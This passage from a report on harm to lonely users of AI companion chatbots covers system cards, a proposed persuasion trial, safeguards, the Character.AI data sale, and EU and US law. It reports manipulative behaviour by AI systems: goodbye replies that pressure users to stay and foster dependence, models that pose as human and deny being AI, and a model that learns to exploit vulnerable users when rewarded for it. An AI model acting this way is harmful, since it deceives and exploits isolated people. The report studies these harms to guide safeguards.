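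OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories, including emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI trains the model to avoid romantic role-play with these users and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. The card gives no separate results on safe responses for adults who are lonely, isolated or short of money.

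Anthropic reports on user well-being and manipulation separately. *Protecting well being of users* focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier models on well-being in general, with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely corrected these by changing the instructions on its website. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8.

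Anthropic's manipulation test covers influence campaigns, in which somebody uses the model against other people, so a good score would not show that the model is safe as a companion. A "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos 5.1, without the usual training to refuse, scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The company cautions that the test seems to have reached its ceiling and relies on simulation.

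Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is unusual in reporting tests with human participants. It draws on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, who break their results down by subject and country but not by loneliness. Adding the three UCLA loneliness questions and the question about finding $2,000 would take participants about a minute.

### A protocol for testing unequal harm

A developer could begin with the cheaper methods. Paired simulations would show which situations produce a difference between lonely and other profiles, and raters who know the users' circumstances would identify unsuitable advice. The developer could then limit a human trial to the few situations that look worst.

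Half of the trial's participants should score 6 or more on the UCLA scale, and half should score less. About half of each group should be financially fragile. Researchers should count social contacts separately, and measure depression and cognition, the main rival explanations in the fraud surveys. They should recruit by telephone, by post and through local charities to reach people who are rarely online.

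The trial would randomly assign participants to three groups of equal size. Two groups would talk to the same friendly chatbot for 15 minutes a day over four weeks. In the last week, the chatbot would try to persuade one group to choose the worse of two harmless options and would discuss the options evenly with the other. Because both groups would have had the same amount of company, the difference between them would be the effect of the persuasion attempt. The interaction term, b3, would be the extra effect on lonely people. The third group would have no assigned chatbot, so comparing it with the others would show whether the chatbot creates dependence or displaces friends.

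| Outcome | Measure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rating of the two options from 0 to 100 | Before the attempt, just after it, and a month later |
| Compliance | Whether the person stakes part of a $5 bonus on the worse option | Just after the attempt |
| Dependence | Questionnaire, signs in the conversations, and attempts to open the chatbot on a day off | Every week, and a month after the end |
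| Other people | Time with friends and family, and whether the person asked anyone about the choice | Every week |

Participants should have a day to decide and be free to ask anyone they like, so that the trial can detect the risk that comes from having nobody to ask.

Nguyen and colleagues defined 14 behaviours that signal dependence in conversations, and openly available language models could detect 12 of them satisfactorily. Of 114 real conversations, 63.2% contained at least one of the behaviours, but only 10.5% contained observable harm to the user or their relationships. At least five in six conversations with a sign of dependence therefore showed no observable harm. The trial should look for signs that accumulate over the weeks, and not count a single affectionate message as a problem.

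The required sample depends on the outcome. For ratings of belief, an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations on lonely people requires

N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.2)² = 3,136

people in the two chatbot groups together. Here 4 comes from the standard error of the interaction, and 2.8 is the number of standard errors needed for 80% power. Compliance needs more people because each person only says yes or no. Suppose that 10% of people choose the worse option without the attempt, and that the attempt raises this to 15% among people who are not lonely and 20% among lonely people. Detecting that difference of five points takes about 5,900 people. With the third group, and allowing for a fifth of participants to drop out, the trial would have to recruit about 11,000.

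A sample of 11,000 people is roughly the size of those in the French trial and the Google DeepMind study, so a large developer could feasibly run the test. If the researchers did not deliberately recruit lonely people, they would need nearly three times as many participants. They could also use the same sample to answer the question about financial fragility, but not to show reliably whether being both lonely and financially fragile is worse than the two effects added together. That would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

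### Reporting the worst group

The simplest improvement to a system card would be to publish the failure rate for each group, with the number of tests and a confidence interval, and to give the highest rate as much prominence as the average. In the invented example of the update, the card would then show the highest rate's rise from 20% to 40% as prominently as the average's fall from 1.38% to 1.29%.

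Developers should name the groups before they see the results, because the worst of several groups tends to look worse than it is. If four groups each have a true failure rate of 5% and each is tested 200 times, the highest of the four measured rates will average about 6.6% by chance alone. One solution is to identify the worst group in half of the data and estimate its failure rate from the other half.

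A small test with no failures is weak evidence of safety. When testers see no failures in *n* independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 20 conversations with lonely users and no failures, the rate could still be about 14%, by an exact calculation, and it takes 300 conversations to lower that limit to 1%. Reports of human trials should also give the effect of the attempted persuasion or exploitation in each group, as well as the rate of bad decisions.

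### Ethical limits

Manipulating lonely people in a trial could harm them, but researchers can't learn how susceptible they are by excluding them. Gressel and colleagues screened out people in severe distress, but commercial chatbots rarely screen their users this way. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. A review committee chaired by independent academics supervised their study, and participants afterwards had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about what had happened.

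A trial in which people befriend a chatbot for a month needs stricter rules than one in which they have a single conversation about investment funds. The chatbot should never ask for secrecy, discourage contact with other people or pretend to be human. Every participant should receive the full bonus whatever they chose. The fee should be modest, because someone who cannot pay the rent may feel unable to refuse a generous one or to leave the trial early. An independent clinician should be able to stop the trial for one person or for everyone, and people at risk of suicide or with active delusions should not take part. Researchers can use replayed conversations to cover some of those cases.

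Ending the trial could hurt participants. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Researchers should tell participants at the start when the trial will end and that the chatbot may at some point give poor advice. The sessions could also become less frequent in the final week. The warning about poor advice would make people more careful, so the trial would probably understate the effect, but that is better than betraying someone who has few other people to trust.

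Companies that already use manipulative features could test their effects more safely by removing them for a random half of users. For example, the companies behind the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited could turn off replies that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, then measure whether time and spending on the app fall more among lonely people. No user would face more manipulation than before. The companies would still need consent to ask users about loneliness, and would need to end the test early if the harm became obvious.

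The answers to those questions also need protection. Scammers would want a list of lonely and indebted users, and Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to exploit such differences between users when training rewards doing so. Researchers should keep the scores away from the company's marketing and training data, and delete the link to each person's account after the analysis.

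## Safeguards and the law

Tests can show that a chatbot harms some users more than others, but reducing that harm requires changing the product, the payment system or the law. Each safeguard lowers at least one of the four factors in expected harm: exposure, susceptibility, the chance that nobody intervenes, and the size of the loss. Because these factors multiply, several weak safeguards can together reduce expected harm substantially. If each factor falls by a fifth, expected harm falls by about 59% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

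### Reducing exposure

Filters that block scam messages would reduce exposure, but romance-baiting scams are hard to filter. Gressel and colleagues ran such conversations through Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and none detected any of them. The messages look like friendly conversation, and the request for money comes only weeks later. Scammers also encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app, where the dating or social media site can no longer check the messages. The site could warn every user whose new acquaintance suggests switching apps, without having to know who is lonely.

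People's exposure to persuasion and exploitation by companion chatbots depends largely on how long they talk to them. Operators could start by removing manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, which kept people chatting longer in a randomised experiment, although the experiment did not show how much harm the extra time does.

Break reminders, which OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, are a milder measure. Evidence from online gambling suggests they have small effects. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two messages shown to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. Of the players shown a plain message, 0.67% stopped, compared with 1.39% of those shown a fuller one that mentioned how few people play for so long.

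New York and California set the interval for reminders at three hours of continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see one. The large French trial asked people to have just one personal conversation a day with a chatbot, and this still made them lonelier. Reminders based on total weekly use would reach more of the people who are gradually replacing friends with a chatbot.

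### Reducing susceptibility

The simplest way to make users more careful is to tell them that they are talking to an AI. Disclosure could expose a scammer's chatbot that poses as a human, but Gressel and colleagues found that every major vendor's model would impersonate a person and deny being an AI, even when prompted to disclose it. A criminal can also run an open model without a disclosure rule.

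Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does less for users who already know. Users of companion chatbots generally know that they are talking to software and become attached anyway. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages and found that labelling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure can still help someone who is confused, as Thongbue Wongbandue was, if the label stays on the screen and the chatbot does not contradict it.

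Telling people how a chatbot is trying to influence them seems to work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out and explained manipulative tactics during the conversation and disclosed the chatbot's hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

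This is a large effect, but every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the interface helps people tell bad advice from good or just makes them distrust anything with a warning. Participants who have read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to report that it changed their minds. A company that profits from manipulation has little reason to label it, and an independent tool would have to guess the company's incentives.

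Twelve people interviewed about a prototype mostly ignored a panel listing every tactic used so far, because it contained too much information. They paid more attention to short labels directly under the messages. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosing an adviser's bias backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A user attached to a chatbot might feel the same pressure if refusing its advice seems like an accusation.

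In a field experiment that Susanne Scheibe and colleagues published in 2014, a former telemarketer phoned past fraud victims with a mock scam two or four weeks after they had received a scam warning. The warnings reduced outright acceptance of the offer, even if they had described a different scam. In online experiments by Jeremy Burke and colleagues, a few minutes of education about fraud made people less willing to choose fraudulent investments, but the effect lasted six months only if they received a reminder. These results support repeated warnings for everyone. A warning may be less effective once a scammer has become the person's closest friend, because believing it then means losing that friend.

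### Finding someone who can intervene

A trusted contact is a person whom a bank or broker may call if something looks wrong. American brokers must ask their customers to name one. Brokers may also put a temporary hold on a suspicious withdrawal if the customer is 65 or over, or has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. Loneliness alone does not qualify a younger customer for a hold. The most isolated customers may also have nobody to name, so the safeguard works worst for them. A bank could offer them a trained employee or a charity volunteer as a contact.

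A friend or relative is not always the right contact, because relatives sometimes exploit people. Customers should therefore be able to change their contact, and the contact should not gain control of the account.

Payment delays give people time to reconsider. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. But a scammer who talks to the victim all day can use the extra time to explain away the bank's concern. The delay is more likely to help if someone calls the victim and describes the exact story the victim has heard. Banks could test this by randomly assigning suspicious payments to a delay alone or a delay with a call.

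Chatbots can refer lonely users to other people, but "talk to a friend" is poor advice for someone without friends. Introductions to specific people or groups are more promising, since texting a fellow student eased first-semester students' loneliness, while a chatbot did not. However, reducing loneliness may not reduce fraud much, judging by the simulation with data from older people in Chicago.

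A different chatbot could also give a second opinion on an offer. The trials in which GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories are encouraging, but a person in love with a scammer may not ask for a second opinion. The chatbot should be separate from any AI companion the person is attached to, and its operator should earn nothing from the purchase. It should find out about the user's savings and debts before commenting on an investment.

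### Limiting the loss

Britain has gone further than the United States in refunding people who were tricked into making payments. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank may deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. It can't make the deduction from a vulnerable customer, or refuse one whose vulnerability left them unable to protect themselves. The British financial regulator defines vulnerability by personal circumstances, not by a fixed list of groups, so a recent bereavement or severe isolation could count.

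The bank refunds the victim after the fraud, so it can consider that person's circumstances without screening all its customers for loneliness. The refund requirement also gives both banks a financial reason to stop fraud earlier. But the rules do not cover payments abroad or in cryptocurrency, which many romance-baiting scams use. Victims also have to complain, and some are too ashamed to.

Companion apps could limit losses with a default monthly spending cap that users can raise after a day's wait. Such a cap would matter most to people without savings.

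### Protecting everyone or detecting the vulnerable

Most of these measures can apply to everyone or only to people a test identifies as vulnerable. One such test is the Perceived Financial Vulnerability Scale, a six-item questionnaire. Leguizamon and colleagues suggest using it in routine clinical or community assessments to find older people who might benefit from education or monitoring.

In their follow-up sample, 6.25% of people later reported fraud. The scale's highest score group contained 63% of these victims (its sensitivity), while 71% of the people who reported no fraud scored lower (its specificity). The chance that a person with a high score was later defrauded follows from Bayes' rule:

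sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= 0.63 × 0.0625 ÷ (0.63 × 0.0625 + 0.29 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.13

For every 10,000 people, the test would flag about 3,113, of whom 394, or about 13%, would later be defrauded. That is roughly twice the average rate. The test would miss another 231 victims.

The calculation is uncertain because the sample included only 19 victims, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 41% to 81%. The researchers also set the cutoff by dividing the same sample into thirds, so a new sample could give different results. The scale measures worries about money, so a loneliness questionnaire might do better or worse.

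Whether such a test is worth using depends on the safeguard that follows. The table assumes that this safeguard prevents a quarter of frauds among the people who receive it.

| Per 10,000 people | Protect everyone | Protect only those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive the safeguard | 10,000 | 3,113 |
| Future victims among them | 625 | 394 |
| Frauds prevented | 156 | 98 |
| People protected per fraud prevented | 64 | 32 |

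Targeting the safeguard halves the number of people who receive it for each fraud prevented, but allows 58 frauds that universal protection would have stopped. Everyone should get a safeguard that costs almost nothing, such as a warning, but an organisation might be able to afford an hour with a trained adviser only for those flagged.

Protecting everyone can also reduce inequality without identifying who is lonely. A safeguard that halves everyone's susceptibility saves $50 a year per person in a group with an expected loss of $100 each, and $253 in a group with an expected loss of $506. This holds only if the safeguard works equally well for both groups, which is a good reason to test it on lonely people before relying on it.

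Detection has other drawbacks. A company has to collect or infer sensitive information, perhaps from conversations that users thought were private. Users may resent being treated as incapable because they live alone, and an adult who knowingly prefers a chatbot's company on some evenings has a right to that choice. People who fear being labelled "vulnerable" may hide their loneliness from services that could help. An older person, for example, may worry that admitting they are lonely will lead relatives to take over their bank account.

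A loneliness detector could also help people who want to exploit the lonely, including the scam workers who now look for such targets by hand. A company could use its scores to time a subscription offer for when a user feels loneliest. Operators can avoid some of these problems by looking for risky events instead of lonely people. For example, a first large payment to a new cryptocurrency account or a chatbot's request for secrecy is a reason to intervene whether or not the user is lonely.

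### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale along with its users' conversations. The records cover more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the records include conversations about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters presented as therapists or physicians. The data link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and to the risk scores the company gave users it had flagged.

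Those scores are an example of how a record of vulnerability can quickly become a commercial asset. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors have an interest in selling anything of value, including such scores, whatever the company's reason for creating them.

The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company asked to keep its financial sponsor confidential. The judge insisted on disclosure, and Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the sponsor was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

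In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the conversations. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general says the court has also ordered a review of any sale of user data by an independent privacy expert.

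Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The company says that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the buyer is committed to its existing privacy standards. No accounts of users under 18 will transfer. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

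The company rightly argues that deleting every history would abruptly end relationships that some users value, but the buyer could have let each adult choose between transfer and deletion before the sale. The exclusion covers only the accounts of people who are now under 18, whereas the attorneys general objected to selling any chats that users wrote as minors. The sale may therefore include chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 16, as well as those of a child who gave a false age. The announced terms include no comparable exclusion for adults who confided in a chatbot because they had nobody else.

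### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in directly banning AI that exploits vulnerable people. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. The company need not have intended the harm.

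The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, define a specific social or economic situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. Extreme poverty qualifies, and temporary unemployment or excessive debt may too. Loneliness alone does not, because anyone can experience it. The guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could take a broader view.

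Lonely people may still be protected on another ground. Someone with long-term depression might qualify through disability, and a lonely 80-year-old through age. The guidelines mention that manipulators can exploit the isolation many older people experience. But the vulnerability must be due to one of the listed grounds, so age may not be enough to protect a mentally sharp 70-year-old widower who is susceptible only because he misses his wife.

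A separate ban in Article 5(1)(a) has no list of protected groups, and the Commission says it may cover the exploitation of loneliness. One of its examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and may cause suicidal behaviour. However, this ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof of that impairment. Regulators usually judge the effect on an average member of the targeted group, although they can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. A case about a lonely 40-year-old is therefore possible but harder to prove.

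Both bans require significant harm, which the Act does not define. The Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A manipulative goodbye that delays someone by 80 seconds would fall far short of significant harm. The same tactic used every night for a year would be more likely to qualify if the person grew more dependent and lost friends. A loss of $1,000 might be significant for a household without savings but not for a rich one.

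The Commission also asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. A provider might not be responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events the provider knows nothing about. But a developer would struggle to use that defence if its own tests had shown that a chatbot harmed isolated users. This could discourage companies from running such tests, unless regulators also treat failing to test as a failure of care.

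The bans do not rule out ordinary persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission is likely to consider persuasion lawful if the system is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and complies with other laws.

Some lawyers criticised the list of protected groups before the guidelines appeared. A post on the blog of Oxford University Press (2024) argues that "social or economic situation" is not clear or foreseeable enough for a strict ban. Galli and Novelli (2024) see the same phrase as an opportunity. In *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, they argue that talking to an AI makes everyone vulnerable to some degree, depending on its design, and that "specific social situation" could cover this. Their reading might protect a user whom an app had made dependent, even if the user was not old, disabled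 or poor. The Commission's exclusion of loneliness makes that reading less likely to succeed, although dependence caused by a product is different from loneliness the user already felt.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August of that year, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. As of early 2026, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. There has been more enforcement under privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, two years after restricting the app over risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

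### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both laws cover chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user, but not ordinary customer-service bots.

| Requirement | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users if a reasonable person might be misled; known minors in every case |
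| Suggest a break | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Have a procedure for suicidal statements, with referral to a crisis service | All users | All users |
| Limit sexually explicit material | None | Known minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured people, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses if greater |

A lonely adult in either state is entitled to disclosure and to a crisis referral if they mention suicide. Neither law stops a chatbot from pleading with adults to stay, encouraging them to drop their friends, or charging them more as they grow attached. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but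 the reports will not show whether the referrals helped.

A 2025 Utah law protects adults' data more directly by barring companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling what users tell them, with a few exceptions. It applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, so a companion presented only as a friend may not be covered.

Federal proposals have focused on children. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The following month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge some state AI laws and to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order exempted child safety laws from the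 proposed override, but not laws that protect lonely adults.

Enforcement has also focused on minors. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, mainly over harm to children, and the company settled several private lawsuits about teenagers the same year. In 2025, it had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), though adults could still have them.

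There are good reasons to start safeguards with children, because age is easier to define than loneliness and the law already limits children's freedom in many ways. But an isolated adult can have less supervision than a child, since no parent will look at their phone. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue in *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* that recent suicides and other alleged harms have exposed gaps in existing law.

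General consumer protection law covers part of this gap because it applies to adults whether or not they are lonely. The attorneys general who opposed the Character.AI sale argue that its chatbot service appears to violate state bans on unfair and deceptive practices. They also told the court that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. If the court agrees, the buyer will have to keep those safeguards for adult users too.
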